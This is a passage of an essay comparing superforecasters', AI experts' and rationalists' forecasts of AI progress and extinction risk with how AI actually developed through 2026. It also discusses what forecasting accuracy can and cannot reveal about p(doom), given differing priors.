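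| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. On each of the four tests, the experts had given the actual result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The overall ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably much nearer to that of a single test than to the 65 or so to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios as if the tests were independent.

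Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, so they were more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen, which didn't. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

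Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, says that superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as experts'. Both groups ended near 8, which is where electricity sits on the scale.

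Superforecasters and experts on the panel also both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the AI experts did, although the definition was different. The superforecasters on the panel no longer seem more sceptical than the experts about what AI will be able to do.

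The panel has its own problems. After readers complained, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which had misreported a question framed as a prediction of what other panelists would say. The panel also has a financial connection to the people whose views are in dispute, through a $1,071,000 grant to create it, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. But the results don't obviously favour the funder's side. The institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

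Those forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

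In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that when a company leader predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

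Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years.

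The rationalists' forecasts look good in this comparison. Todd reports that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander's scenario "AI 2027", which was widely considered extreme. The scenario even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd has a stake in the results, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours and was grading some of his own predictions, but he graded himself harshly. Although he had been more bullish than most of the panel, he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. His revenue forecast may turn out too high, but he and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large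 effects on GDP or employment.

The word "everyone" in Todd's title is also a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined another set of forecasts, for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters were close on several other tests and clearly too low only on Cybench, which they missed by 20 points. Predicting test results one year ahead is much easier than predicting four years of progress, which participants in the 2022 tournament were trying to do.

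### What a good record can show

Todd's comparison is relevant to only one part of a p(doom), the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives within the period the forecast covers. Nobody can yet score forecasts of whether that AI would then cause a catastrophe.

Becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive raises a person's p(doom) by a larger proportion if they previously thought its arrival unlikely. Suppose Yusuf thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, which makes his p(doom) 0.5%. If recent progress convinced him that powerful AI was certain to arrive, his p(doom) would rise tenfold to 5%. The sceptics in the 22-person study already thought its arrival was 90% likely, so becoming certain would raise their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

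Faster progress could also make a catastrophe more likely once powerful AI arrives. In the tournament, less worried participants often expected regulation or a slowdown in AI progress to keep dangerous systems out of use. If powerful AI arrives in 2032 instead of 2070, governments will have much less time to regulate it and researchers less time to make it safe. Someone whose optimism depended on having decades to prepare should be more worried now.

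A run of bad forecasts might also be a reason to trust someone's judgment less in general. A superforecaster who missed four AI results because she assumed dramatic change is unlikely may be dismissing extinction for the same reason. But that assumption could be much more reliable for extinction, which would require people to fail at preventing something they badly want to avoid, whereas companies were spending billions of dollars to raise the test scores.

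The tournament data don't support either side. When the institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero, meaning the most accurate participants were about as worried as the others. Karger had half expected this, because people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't had made similar short-range forecasts. If both groups expect the same things over the next two years, comparing their accuracy over that period can't establish which group is right about long-term risk.

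A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that two of the best forecasting groups, Sempere's Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that this was a tiny sample, affected by which forecasters belong to the community.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the people who expected fast progress will have been right again, but we still won't know how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe.

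### Which side is relying on its priors?

Two people with different priors can accept the same evidence and end up further apart. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and someone who puts it at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. If both agree that a test result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, the first person rises to about 77% and the second to about 1%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 76, even though both updated in the same way.

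If the two sides began with very different assumptions, it isn't surprising that they still disagreed after 100 hours of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think the tournament's participants behaved like people looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and that this became easier as the questions moved further into the future, because nobody would ever be able to show them they were wrong.

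Participants who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were, as we would expect of people who spend much of their time with others who share their fears and come to think those fears are normal. This supports the idea that the communities have influenced their members' sense of what is reasonable.

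The institute also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. If most participants give low estimates, anyone who has a low estimate and assumes that others think alike will predict their answers well, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that better judges are less worried.

Sceptics rely on priors too. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, such as whether there would be protests in some country, where expecting little change is often right. Among the tournament's first 38 results, a simple rule that assumed no change did better than individual forecasters in either group. Someone who has been rewarded for years for doubting dramatic predictions will sensibly doubt that AI will kill everyone. The same habit led superforecasters to give the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

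Some of the difference seems to have little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Karger suspects that the two groups disagree about how fragile the world is, and the 22-person study found significant evidence for this explanation. Effective altruism could have taught people to see the world as fragile, since *The Precipice* covers all of these dangers. But people might equally have had that outlook since childhood and been drawn to effective altruism because of it.

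The LEAP panel, which includes experts from outside AI, gives lower estimates than the tournament's AI experts did. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. In 2026 the LEAP experts put it at 10% even if AI progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. AI had advanced enormously in those four years, so we might have expected higher figures. The lower ones may mean that the 2022 experts started from an unusually high prior, or only that people outside the field know less about the danger.

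One of the widest disagreements in the tournament was about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups were much closer on when AI would write bestselling novels or pass difficult tests, but they disagreed about whether a world with such systems would still change at roughly the usual speed. That disagreement probably affects their estimates of extinction too. A year of growth above 15% would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of the future, and people could check whether it had happened, which they could not do after extinction.
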